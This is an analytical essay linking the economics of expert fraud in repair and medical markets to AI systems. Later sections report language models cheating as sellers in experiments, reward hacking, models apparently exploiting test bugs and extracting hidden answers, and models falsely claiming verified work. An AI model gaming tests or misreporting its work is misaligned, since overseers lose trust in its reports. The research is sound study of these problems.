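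Competition shifts gains to buyers. If buyers can choose among four sellers, the theory predicts that the price under liability usually falls to 5 and the prices under verifiability usually fall to 3 and 7. Competition also revives trade when there are no safeguards, because one seller can now serve several buyers, and earning 1 from each can beat an outside option of 1.6. But every buyer then gets the cheap treatment, and the market realises less than a seventh of the possible gains. Participants in the experiment behaved much more as predicted under liability than under verifiability.

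### What happens without each assumption

In the model, either safeguard is enough on its own, so removing only one does no harm. If both are removed, trade collapses when buyers don't value a repair highly enough, and otherwise continues at low quality. Suppose a working car in the example were worth 20. A treatment that works half the time would then be worth 10 on average, so the buyer would pay 8 for it and the seller would earn 6. They would trade, but everyone with a major problem would still have a broken car.

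Homogeneity matters when an expert has market power and can offer different terms to different people. Suppose the costs and values are those in the example, there is no outside option, and treatments are verifiable. Half of a garage's customers are careful drivers, who have a major problem 20 per cent of the time, and half are careless, with a major problem 80 per cent of the time. The garage can't tell them apart. Honest service costs it 2.8 on average for a careful driver and 5.2 for a careless one. For both groups to accept the same honest terms, its markup can be at most 4.8, because careless drivers will not pay more than 10 on average.

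The garage can earn more by making two offers. The first is honest service with a markup of 7.2, which costs careful drivers 10 on average and would cost careless drivers 12.4. The second is the expensive repair for 10, whatever the problem. Careless drivers take the second offer, which earns the garage 4, and careful drivers have no reason to switch to it. The garage's average profit rises from 4.8 to 5.6, and one in five careless drivers gets an expensive repair that she didn't need.

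Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove a more general version of this result, with many degrees of risk instead of two. If buyers differ in how much they value a repair rather than in their risk, an expert of this kind undertreats some of them. Competition between experts removes both distortions by pushing prices down to cost. Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit that, strictly speaking, homogeneity never holds in practice.

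Commitment matters when liability holds but verifiability does not. A flat fee makes people with minor problems pay part of the cost of major ones. If a second diagnosis is cheap, a rival can attract the minor cases by offering small repairs at a lower price, so the flat fee cannot last. Some garages then specialise in small repairs, and drivers with major problems pay for two diagnoses. If a rule restricts experts' pricing, they may instead overcharge some of the time. When experts compete, verifiability prevents both outcomes because it lets each price stay so close to cost that shopping around saves nothing.

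### What the model leaves out

The model is a benchmark, and people's experience of garages and clinics suggests that some of its assumptions fail. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) review much of the work that followed it. In several later models, changing a single assumption brings back fraud or waste.

Buyers in the model know what each treatment costs the expert, so they can recognise equal markups. Hilger (2016), in *Why Don't People Trust Experts?*, drops this assumption and finds that some mistreatment is then certain under a wide range of market conditions. In the example above, a buyer who sees prices of 6 and 10 trusts them because she believes the costs are 2 and 6. If the cheap treatment really costs 1, the seller earns 5 on it and only 4 on the expensive one, so he supplies the cheap one every time. Few car owners know what a repair costs the garage, so I think this objection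 is among the most damaging to the equal-markup result.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer question their own result. Many people suspect that a garage will sell them an engine when a fuse would do, even if they can see the new engine and will pay only if the car runs. Both safeguards hold here, so the model predicts that this fraud won't happen. They argue that it may happen anyway because the prices needed to prevent it are hard to charge. A garage with idle mechanics would have to earn as much profit on the fuse as on the engine, and customers would complain about such an expensive fuse. A busy garage needs only to earn the same profit per hour on both jobs, which is easier. They suggest choosing an expert with a long queue until somebody finds a better solution.

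Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, model two suppliers who charge the same hourly price and have queues whose length customers learn only when they visit. Customers differ in their patience and search costs. No equilibrium in the model is free of fraud, and the amount of fraud depends on the length of the queues. Chiu and Karni limit this claim to services where customers may have to wait. Obradovits and Plaickner (2023) instead attribute overtreatment to search costs, in a market where buyers can either visit a liable expert or gamble on a minor treatment from another firm. More competition between experts may not help in that market.

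The standard model allows only two problems, but a dashboard warning light can have more than ten causes. *Equilibrium Information in Credence Goods* (Liu and Ma, 2022) allows a continuous range of problems. Its expert is liable, and he names a price after the diagnosis instead of posting one in advance. In one equilibrium, he offers every repair at the same price and turns away any car that would cost him more than that to fix. He can't charge more for the worst cars, because buyers can't tell how bad their problem is and would refuse to pay the higher price. Some serious problems therefore go unrepaired even though fixing them would be worth the cost.

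Liu and Ma also find that the expert can do better with a less precise diagnosis. If his test shows only whether the problem lies above or below some cutoff, and the buyer knows this, both reason from the same averages. With a well-chosen cutoff, the expert makes every worthwhile repair.

The buyer in the standard model can't investigate a recommendation. Kim (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, lets her pay to do so and finds that cheaper checking does not always help her. If checking is prohibitively expensive, she gains nothing from the market and rejects some useful treatments. If checking is free, the expert is credible but sets prices that take the whole benefit. She gains only when the cost is in between.

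Diagnosis in the standard model takes the expert no effort. If it did, a seller with equal markups would have no financial reason to examine the car carefully, or at all, because he earns 4 whatever he finds. The flat fee of 8 under liability gives him a reason. He earns 4 if he diagnoses the car, but only 2 if he skips the diagnosis and supplies the expensive treatment every time to be safe, so he will examine the car as long as the effort costs him less than 2.

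Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003), in *Second Opinions and Price Competition*, study a market in which buyers can collect several opinions but can't observe how much effort each expert puts into diagnosis. They find that price competition discourages careful diagnosis, and that the outcome is worse than the best one possible when effort is hidden.

Experts also make honest mistakes, which the standard model excludes. Liu and colleagues add a less skilled type of expert, whose diagnosis is correct only with probability *q*, where *q* is between 0.5 and 1. Their model assumes that treatments are verifiable but experts are not liable.

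An unreliable diagnosis is sometimes worth ignoring. With the numbers from the worked example, an expert who follows his diagnosis creates an average value of 1 + 5*q*, while one who gives everybody the expensive treatment creates 10 − 6 = 4. The two are equal when *q* is 0.6, so a mechanic who is right less than 60 per cent of the time should replace every engine. This looks the same as overtreatment, but it is the best he can do for his customers given his limited skill.

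Liu and colleagues find that the market still works efficiently if buyers can see how skilled an expert is. If they can't, skilled and unskilled experts can post the same prices, and the skilled expert earns less than he would if buyers recognised his skill. Unskilled experts may follow diagnoses they should ignore, or skilled experts may ignore diagnoses they should follow.

The assumption about indifferent experts also matters here. "Honest" could mean that an indifferent expert follows his diagnosis, or that he does whatever is best for the buyer on average. The two rules are the same if diagnosis is perfect. If it is imperfect, an efficient equilibrium always exists under the second rule but not always under the first, and inefficient equilibria can exist under both.

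Better diagnosis doesn't always help. If experts have settled into giving everyone the expensive treatment, a small improvement in the weaker experts' accuracy changes nothing, because experts aren't acting on their diagnoses. A large enough improvement guarantees an efficient outcome, and Liu and colleagues mention AI-supported diagnostic tools as one way to achieve that improvement.

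## What laboratory and field experiments on expert fraud have found

In the standard model, either liability or verifiability is enough to keep an expert honest. When Dulleck and colleagues had students play the model as a game for money, liability worked about as well as the theory predicts, but verifiability on its own hardly worked. Other researchers have looked for fraud in real taxis, clinics and repair shops, and two recent studies had language models play the expert.

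### The 2011 experiment

The 936 participants played in groups of four sellers and four buyers, and kept their roles for all 16 rounds. The costs and values matched those in the worked example above. Participants had to answer questions about the rules correctly before starting, and they earned 14 euros on average. After each round, a buyer saw her earnings, from which she could tell the price and whether the treatment had worked.

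Dulleck and colleagues varied whether a market had liability, verifiability, reputation and competition, which gave 16 conditions. They enforced liability and verifiability by removing the choices that would break those rules. With reputation, each seller had a fixed label, so a buyer could remember how he had treated her but could not see how he had treated other buyers. With competition, she saw all four sellers' prices and chose among them instead of being assigned one at random.

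The first figure in each table cell is the percentage of buyers who traded. The second is efficiency, the gains people made over their outside options as a percentage of the largest possible gains.

| | Neither safeguard | Verifiability | Liability | Both safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 45 / 18 | 50 / 16 | 82 / 84 | 82 / 81 |
| **Reputation** | 63 / 27 | 60 / 30 | 76 / 72 | 76 / 71 |
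| **Competition** | 73 / 13 | 88 / 34 | 99 / 92 | 98 / 88 |
| **Reputation and competition** | 85 / 14 | 93 / 46 | 98 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

The baseline row is the most direct test of the theory. The theory predicts no trade in the market without liability or verifiability, and full efficiency in the other three markets. Results with liability came fairly close to this prediction, but verifiability made no significant difference to trade or efficiency.

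Undertreatment caused most of the harm. Sellers undertreated 53 per cent of major problems when there were no safeguards, and 60 per cent when verifiability was the only safeguard. Buyers in these two markets earned about 1 per round, so they would have earned more by staying out. Overtreatment was rare in every baseline market, at 6 per cent or less. Under liability alone, sellers overcharged three-quarters of the buyers with minor problems, but this cost the buyers little because most sellers set their two prices close together.

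Some sellers were honest even though they could earn more by cheating and buyers could not identify them. With neither safeguard, 27 per cent of sellers supplied the right treatment in all 16 rounds, which helps to explain why the predicted collapse in trade did not happen. About as many, 13 of 48, supplied the cheap treatment and charged the higher price every time. With verifiability alone, only 16 per cent were honest in every round.

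Buyers were slow to learn which kind of market they were in. After a treatment that worked, 57 per cent traded again in the next round, compared with 32 per cent after being undertreated. But a buyer with a minor problem can't be undertreated, so even the worst seller's treatment worked for about half of his customers.

### Why verifiability failed

Verifiability is supposed to work because sellers post equal markups, but only about 4 per cent of the price lists in the verifiability market had them. About 95 per cent had a larger markup on the cheap treatment. The most common prices were 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. At these prices, an honest seller splits the gains equally with the buyer, and each earns 4 from a cheap treatment and 2 from an expensive one. But a seller who always supplies the cheap treatment earns 4 every time, while the buyer loses 1 on average.

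Sellers who posted equal markups still overtreated 40 per cent of the buyers with minor problems, though they earned nothing extra by it. The most common equal-markup prices were 4 and 8, which earn the seller 2 whichever treatment he provides. A buyer with a minor problem earns 6 if he treats her properly and 2 if he overtreats her. A seller who dislikes earning less than his customer can therefore make their earnings equal, at no cost to himself, by wasting 4 on a treatment she doesn't need.

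*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a later paper by Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck that builds a general explanation on this point. Sellers differ in how they feel about other people's earnings. The theory predicts the worst outcome when there are no safeguards, so generous sellers can only improve on it. With equal markups, it predicts the best outcome, which envious or spiteful sellers can only make worse. These differences matter much less under liability, because a seller can't undertreat, and overtreating loses him money without costing the buyer any more than overcharging would. In an experiment with fixed prices, the same team found that only a minority of sellers acted as if they cared solely about their own earnings.

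This explanation fits the data well, but Dulleck and colleagues mention others that may also contribute. An undertreated buyer notices and usually loses money, whereas an overcharged buyer still has a working repair and doesn't know that anything is wrong. Buyers may therefore avoid markets with undertreatment more than markets with overcharging, even if the average cost to them is similar.

The result counts against the advice to have the mechanic put the old part in the trunk. Dulleck and Kerschbamer recommended this in their survey, and in the 2011 paper they call it somewhat ironic that verifiability was of practically no help. The table suggests that this slightly understates its effect. With competition, efficiency was 34 per cent under verifiability and 13 per cent with neither safeguard, and the gap was wider when buyers could also recognise sellers. Showing buyers what they received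 seems to help somewhat if they can compare sellers, but much less than liability does.

### What reputation and competition added

Reputation made a significant difference only in the market without safeguards. There, trade rose from 45 to 63 per cent and overcharging fell from 88 to 62 per cent, but sellers undertreated as often as before. Sellers earned more because buyers trusted them more, while buyers still earned less than they would have by staying out of the market.

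Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran on experience goods, in which reputation had large effects. Those experiments are a special case of the same game, where every buyer needs the expensive treatment. A cheap treatment then always fails, so the buyer always detects cheating and a good reputation is worth more. In the credence version, a bad seller gets credit for every minor problem that comes his way. (Buyers in the 2011 experiment also couldn't share their experiences, which may have weakened reputation further.)

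Competition cut prices by about two points and brought nearly everyone into the market, but it did not make sellers more honest. Without safeguards, buyers went to sellers with low prices, and sellers undertreated 73 per cent of major problems. Under liability, competition moved almost all the gains to buyers, because sellers undercut each other so far that they earned less on average than the 1.6 they would have received for doing nothing.

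### Fraud outside the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what each buyer needs and so knows when a seller has cheated. Researchers who study real experts need another way to detect cheating. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review field experiments in which the sellers do not know they are being studied.

Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a patient who needed no dental treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland, and counted any recommendation of treatment as overtreatment. Fifty dentists (28 per cent) recommended treatment. A single visit can't show whether a dentist was dishonest, mistaken or overcautious. But dentists recommended treatment more often when the patient appeared to have a low socio-economic status, which honest error doesn't explain well because the patient's teeth were the same.

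Researchers can detect overtreatment with a healthy patient, but to detect undertreatment they need a customer whose problem they already know. Schneider made undercover visits to car garages and found that more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. Dulleck and colleagues report that his study also found mechanics who neglected urgent defects and others who billed for parts and labour they had not supplied. The garages therefore committed all three kinds of fraud in the standard model: overtreatment, undertreatment and overcharging.

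Researchers can also study fraud by comparing two groups of customers, without judging any single repair. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter took computers to repair shops in Austria and told some of the shops that an insurer would pay. The average bill was about 70 euros when they did not mention insurance, and more than 80 per cent higher when they did. Insurance did not change what repairs a computer needed, so the difference in bills measures how the shops responded to insurance. The shops mainly replaced more parts than necessary and billed for more working time.

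In a later experiment in Germany, undercover customers gave the shop no guess about the fault, a correct guess or a false one. A correct guess made no difference to prices, but a false one doubled them. A customer who gets an uncertain diagnosis from the internet may therefore do better not to mention it.

Taxi rides are easier to audit than repairs, because researchers can detect detours from the distance driven and false bills from the fare. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013), in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, sent research assistants on 348 rides in Athens. Some posed as locals, some said in Greek that they didn't know the city, and others said so in English. About 45 per cent of drivers took at least a short detour, which counts as overtreatment, and 11 per cent overcharged, asking for more than the distance driven justified.

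Drivers chose the type of fraud according to what the passenger seemed not to know. Their detours were about twice as long for both groups of strangers to the city as for locals. Overcharging rose from 6 to 22 per cent when the passenger seemed not to know the local tariffs. The passenger's apparent income made no difference. In a second experiment, reported in *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter had some passengers mention that their employer would pay. Drivers overcharged 37 per cent of these passengers and 20 per cent of the others.

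The field experiments mostly found experts doing or charging too much, whereas the students mostly did too little. Part of the difference may lie in the method, since a customer who needs no treatment can't be undertreated. Dulleck and colleagues suggest three other reasons, mainly with medicine in mind. Doctors often can't set their own prices, and the prices set for them may favour the expensive treatment. A doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis and fears a lawsuit has a reason to do more than necessary. And patients worry less about the cost when an insurer pays. Professional habits may also matter, since car mechanics in a laboratory experiment by Beck and colleagues supplied unnecessary services more often than other participants did.

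These results give only limited support to the idea that liability solves the problem, because sellers in the laboratory could not break the liability rule. Outside the laboratory, enforcing liability depends on proving that a repair or treatment was inadequate, which is often difficult.

### A language model as the expert

The 2011 game has become a standard test, and economists can now have a language model play it. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the other models he tried had trouble following the rules. Four sellers competed for four buyers in a single round, with the same costs and values as in 2011, except that a seller without customers earned nothing.

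When the model played the seller, Erlei told it to maximise its own payoff, to care only about fairness between itself and the buyer, or to maximise their total payoff. In a fourth condition, he gave it no objective. In the first set of markets, the model also played the buyers.

Without liability, the model bought nothing as a buyer under any of the four objectives. Buyers could not see the seller's objective, and the prices were too high for a buyer who expected to be cheated. With liability, every buyer traded.

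The seller's choices depended heavily on its objective. With no safeguards, the model told to maximise its own payoff always undertreated and overcharged, and the model with no objective often did so. The model was mostly honest when given a fairness or total-payoff objective. Each seller decided in advance how to treat every possible customer, so Erlei could observe these choices even when nobody bought.

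But neither objective made the model honest under every rule. The model told to be fair still undertreated about half of the major problems under verifiability. The model told to maximise the total payoff overcharged 92 per cent of the time under liability. Overcharging leaves the total unchanged, so that objective did not penalise it.

Erlei also ran the game with about 300 Americans as sellers and about 300 as buyers. Only 15 to 20 per cent of the sellers overcharged, although they would never meet the buyer again, and about 30 per cent cheated at least one buyer in some way. He then had human buyers play with Claude as the seller, after telling it to maximise its payoff on behalf of a real person. With no safeguards, 44 to 50 per cent of buyers traded with Claude, depending on the examples it was given, while 66 per cent traded with human sellers. The difference disappeared under liability.

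One version of the model was shown 300 decisions from the human markets. Under verifiability, it charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, an equal markup on each, and attracted as many buyers as the human sellers did. It then gave every buyer the cheap treatment. The equal-markup result assumes that a seller with nothing to gain from cheating will treat buyers honestly, which this model did not do. Its buyers could expect to earn 1, less than if they had stayed out of the market.

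In the last set of markets, human sellers could hand their decisions to the model, and most did. When they could also choose its objective, they most often chose their own payoff or the total payoff. In markets without safeguards, 53 per cent of buyers who couldn't see the objective chose a model that maximised the seller's payoff, because it had the lowest prices. When buyers could see the objective, this share fell to 11 per cent, and the share choosing a model that maximised the total payoff rose from 20 to 58 per cent. Total income rose from 52 to 74 per cent of the maximum.

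Disclosure worked in this experiment because the objectives shown to buyers were always accurate. A real customer who can't check a repair usually can't check a chatbot's instructions either. Sellers also had a reason to hide the objectives, because without safeguards they earned the most when the model pursued the sellers' payoff and buyers didn't know.

### Markets made up of language-model agents

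Erlei's games lasted one round, so they could not test reputation. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for both sellers and buyers and ran some markets for 16 rounds. They used the same four objectives and ran 15 of these longer markets in each condition.

In single rounds, the model handled prices badly as both seller and buyer. Under verifiability, sellers given no objective charged about 4 and 7, which makes the cheap treatment more profitable. All the buyers accepted, although they could expect to earn more by staying out. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff charged about 5 and 9, which gave both treatments the same markup, and no buyer accepted. The buyers may have been right to refuse, since Erlei and Meub found widespread fraud among these sellers too. But the buyers bought when prices were low and don't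 seem to have reasoned about markups.

Over 16 rounds, competition lowered prices until most buyers traded, but the sellers' honesty hardly changed. The table shows the percentage of major problems that sellers undertreated, alongside the percentage for students in the 2011 competitive markets.

| Seller | Neither safeguard | Verifiability | Reputation | Reputation and verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
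| **Students (2011)** | 73 | 53 | 64 | 36 |
| **GPT-5.1, no objective** | 100 | 100 | 87 | 99 |
| **GPT-5.1, own payoff** | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| **GPT-5.1, fairness** | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| **GPT-5.1, total payoff** | 6 | 3 | 3 | 13 |

A sentence in the prompt changed the model's behaviour far more than verifiability or reputation did. The students were a mix of honest and dishonest people, while copies of one model given the same objective nearly all behaved the same way. The honest objectives also had drawbacks. Sellers told to be fair often overtreated, which narrows the gap between a seller's earnings and a buyer's. Sellers told to maximise the total payoff set prices so low that they lost money in the markets without safeguards, which a real business could not sustain.

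Erlei and Meub report that reputation had mixed effects on income. When sellers maximised their own payoff in markets without safeguards, buyers and sellers together earned about 15 per round without reputation and less than 10 with it. When sellers had no objective, reputation raised total income. Verifiability often lowered income. By contrast, Erlei and Meub say it consistently helps in human markets, but their comparison covers only the competitive markets in the 2011 experiment and omits the baseline, where verifiability had no effect.

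The published averages are a reason to doubt some of these income effects. If sellers undertreat every buyer with a major problem, treatments work only for buyers with minor problems, who should be half of the total. But the average prices and earnings of the sellers who maximised their own payoff imply that about 69 per cent of treatments worked without reputation and about 48 per cent with it. These sellers undertreated every major problem in both conditions, so buyers in the condition without reputation seem to have had more minor problems by chance. The same calculation for sellers with no objective gives about 63 per cent without safeguards and 40 per cent with verifiability. The undertreatment rates in the table are better evidence because they do not depend on how many buyers happened to have minor problems.

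### From the game to a model's ordinary work

These experiments apply most directly to AI systems that sell things. A firm that tells a chatbot to maximise revenue from customers who can't judge its advice has set up something close to Erlei's game. Claude and GPT-5.1 both cheated almost always when told to maximise their own payoff, and GPT-5.1 also undertreated nearly every major problem when it had no objective. A firm therefore can't assume that a model will be honest just because it wasn't told to be selfish.

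The games are much weaker evidence about how often a model does too little or too much when someone asks it to fix a program or summarise a report. Cheating in the game is a permitted move with a stated payoff, and the instructions use the neutral labels "Player A" and "Player B" for the two sides. The prompt told the models to find a strategy and plan ahead. Where there was no liability, it also stated that sellers had no legal obligation to solve the buyer's problem. A model may treat this as a puzzle with a correct answer and behave differently towards a user who needs help, so even the condition with no objective is an imperfect measure of the model's normal behaviour.

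As in the standard model, every bad treatment in the game is a choice, but a faulty program may be an AI model's best attempt. The objective in these experiments came from a prompt, not from training, so the results do not show which habits a given reward would produce. Each study also used only one AI model, and newer ones may play differently.

The field experiments suggest a better way to study a model's ordinary work, because the dentists and mechanics did not know they were in an experiment. A researcher could give a model a working program, say that it seems to have a bug, and count how often the model rewrites it. She could also plant a serious fault next to a trivial one and check whether the model repairs both. She would know the right answer in each case, as the researchers did with the healthy patient, and the prompt would not include payoffs or a list of permitted ways to cheat.

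## How underwork, overwork and false claims of work arise in AI training

Erlei told his models what to pursue before each game. In training, a model can learn to cheat without being told to pursue anything. If cheating earns a higher average score than honest work, the model will cheat more often as training goes on.

The three kinds of fraud in car repair each have a counterpart in AI training. Undertreatment corresponds to underwork, as when a model summarises forty documents after reading only ten. Overtreatment corresponds to overwork, as when a model writes a 400-line patch that could have been 40 lines. Overcharging corresponds to a false claim of work, as when a model reports that the tests passed but never ran them.

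### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a task needs full work with probability *h*, and quick work is enough otherwise. An output that passes earns a reward of 1. Full work reduces the model's reward by *k*, perhaps because the developer penalises long outputs or longer jobs run out of time more often. When the model does quick work on a task that needed full work, the evaluator notices the omission with probability *q* and gives the output 0.

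A model that does whatever each task needs earns, on average,

1 − *hk*,

and a model that always does quick work earns

1 − *hq*.

Training therefore favours quick work whenever *q* is below *k*. If *h* is 0.4, *k* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.1, honest work earns 0.92 and constant quick work earns 0.96.

The value of *h* affects how quickly one behaviour wins, but not which one. In a simplified picture of training, each step multiplies the odds of one behaviour against another by *e*^*d*, where *d* is the difference between their average rewards. Suppose the model starts out following the always-quick policy 1 per cent of the time and the honest policy otherwise. With a difference of 0.04, the quick policy becomes as common as the honest one after about 115 steps. If only 4 per cent of tasks needed full work, the difference would be 0.004 and this would take about 1,150 steps. Real training is much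 noisier, and a developer may stop before a small difference has had much effect.

Evaluators may also reward the appearance of effort. Suppose they add a bonus *b* to any passing output that seems to be based on full work. If they can check how much work the model did, only full work earns the bonus, and a model that does full work every time earns 1 − *k* + *b*. This policy earns the most when *b* is larger than *k*, so training favours needless work. When *b* is smaller than *k* − *q*, quick work still earns the most. Honest work earns the most only when *b* is between *k* − *q* and *k*, which are 0.1 and 0.2 here.

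If evaluators can't check the work, the model can collect the bonus just by claiming it did full work. The table shows the average reward for five policies, assuming an evaluator who notices an omission gives a score of 0 and no bonus.

| Policy | No bonus | Bonus of 0.15 | Bonus of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does what each task needs and says so** | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| **Always does quick work and says so** | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
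| **Always does full work** | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| **Does what each task needs, always claims full work** | 0.92 | 1.07 | 1.22 |
| **Always does quick work, always claims full work** | 0.96 | 1.10 | 1.25 |

With a bonus of 0.15 and checkable work, the model can use only the policies in the top three rows, and the honest one scores highest. Without checks, both kinds of false claim score higher than the honest policy. This is true for any positive bonus, because making a false claim takes no work. Needless work then never scores highest, for the same reason that a dishonest mechanic would rather overcharge than overtreat.

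Occasional checks can remove the incentive to make false claims. If evaluators give 0 to any output in which they catch a false claim, then at a bonus of 0.15 they need to catch only about 13 per cent of the false claims on easy tasks to remove it.

### Underwork that passes

Training can lower *q*, which the illustration treats as fixed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge models' outputs before and after the models were trained on imperfect ratings. The study used small models that are now old.

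Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They trained the first with two versions of a reward model. One predicted human judgements of similar arguments, and the other predicted votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. They rewarded the second for passing the two easiest tests available, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with two or three simple tests. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as the human evaluators agreed with each other.

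Wen and colleagues then asked people whether the outputs were correct. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Training raised their approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points and barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The evaluators also accepted more of the wrong outputs:

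| Reward used in training | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgements of similar arguments** | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| **Chatbot Arena votes** | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| **Two easiest program tests** | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the chance of noticing a wrong output fell from 59 to 35 per cent. If *k* were 0.4, a reward that favoured honest work at the start of training would favour quick work by the end.

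The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become lazier. But the programs had become harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test that an evaluator wrote, even though those tests weren't used in training. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the untrained model's program, but the evaluator identified only the untrained model's program as wrong.

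Models trained on true correctness instead became more accurate, and their errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem. The experiment doesn't show that the models held back work they could have done, so it is evidence only about what evaluators fail to catch.

More recent evidence comes from tasks where the model could get a passing score without doing the task. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. It defined cheating as trying to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup. In some cases, the model revealed the task's secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

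The cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's capability very hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half its attempts. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. A less careful evaluator would have recorded some of the cheating as very good work.

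METR doesn't trace the cheating to any particular reward, and believes prompts and task wording can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. The finding shows that a current model cheats when a test makes cheating possible, as the illustration predicts for a low *q*, but it can't confirm the cause.

### Overwork and the length of answers

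Researchers mostly study overwork by counting words. An evaluator has a length bias if she scores an answer higher because it is longer, whether or not the extra text helps. In the illustration, this bias is a bonus for visible effort. The model has to produce the extra words to earn that bonus, whereas it can claim work it hasn't done.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the ones people prefer, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Answers also grow longer when developers replace preferences with a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points. In one set of rubrics, criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and longer answers satisfied more of them. Length showed no such link with criteria that required something to be absent. A model trained on rubrics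 like these can raise its score by mentioning one more thing, and rarely lowers it by doing so.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) notes that long answers can raise scores on HealthBench, a rubric-based test of medical conversations, without being more useful. OpenAI therefore subtracts points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, and adds points for shorter answers. On the hardest version of the test, GPT-5 scored 41.6 before the adjustment and its successor GPT-5.1 scored 41.4, but GPT-5.1's answers were about 40 per cent longer. After the adjustment, GPT-5 scored 34.7 and GPT-5.1 scored 25.4. OpenAI doesn't say whether it uses a similar penalty in training.

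Replacing human raters with language models doesn't reliably remove the bias. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 as judge tended to prefer long wrong answers to short correct ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models as judges and found that most favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. All five usually detected when an answer was shorter because something important was missing. They differed more on filler, which some penalised and others rewarded.

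Some evidence suggests that the bias is modest. *PIKA* (2025) gave a reward model five candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen answers were only 7.5 per cent longer than the rejected ones, and the correlation between length and score was 0.31. The paper concludes that length was not the dominant factor, which seems right. But the reward model picked the longest answer 30.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. Some of those answers were probably longer because they were better. If part of the difference is bias, though, even a small bias repeated over many training steps can make answers much longer.

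Newer reward models can err in the other direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each question had a wrong answer, a correct one of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded correct one of nearly 480 words. Padding the correct answer changed how often each model preferred it to the wrong one, so all five had some length bias. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, penalised the padding enough that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

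The correction can therefore turn overwork into underwork. In the illustration, a length penalty raises *k* on all tasks, including those that need full work. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a test of two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both lowered overall accuracy at predicting people's choices, and the failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. A developer who wants long answers only where they help has to know which tasks need them, which is the diagnosis that the buyer of a credence good lacks.

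### Claims of work that the model did not do

False claims of work are harder to count than words, because a researcher needs to know what the model did as well as what it reported. Developers can check this for their own models. In one case OpenAI describes, GPT-5.6 Sol edited an internal research draft to claim falsely that it had computed and verified an equation. OpenAI's monitoring system, which reads the model's written reasoning, classified the claim as knowingly false. When someone challenged the claim, the model found that the script assigned the known target value, which the integral had never produced. The number in the draft was the expected one, so a reader who checked only the number would have found nothing wrong.

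OpenAI also estimated how common such claims are in ordinary chats. It had each model write a new final reply to past conversations with GPT-5.5, and an automatic judge labelled the replies. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented finished work about 30 per cent less often than GPT-5.5 and concealed uncertainty about 10 per cent less often. OpenAI did not correct for the many comparisons it made, and the simulation's estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, though comparing two simulations cancels some of that error. The improvement may not extend to longer tasks, since in simulated coding work inside OpenAI the new model took more actions that users would strongly object to. Separately, OpenAI reports seeing the model cheat on tasks and fabricate research results, but says the rates remain low.

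Halstead and Westover give an older example that a reader can check by hand. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to factor 6,340,427 (1,861 × 3,407) without skipping steps. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model reached an answer through shortcuts, noted that it had skipped steps against the instructions, and decided to tell the user it hadn't. They chose this example because it was unusually blatant, but they found that with the same prompt, the model consistently failed to find the factors and often claimed it had skipped nothing.

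None of this establishes that reward for apparent effort caused the false claims, but Fein and colleagues offer some indirect support. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without the phrase than with it. When the correct answer had the phrase in front of it, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average. Fein and colleagues didn't test statements about work, but a reward model that gives a lower score for "I'm not entirely sure" may well do the same for "I didn't run the tests".

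### Bills for hidden reasoning

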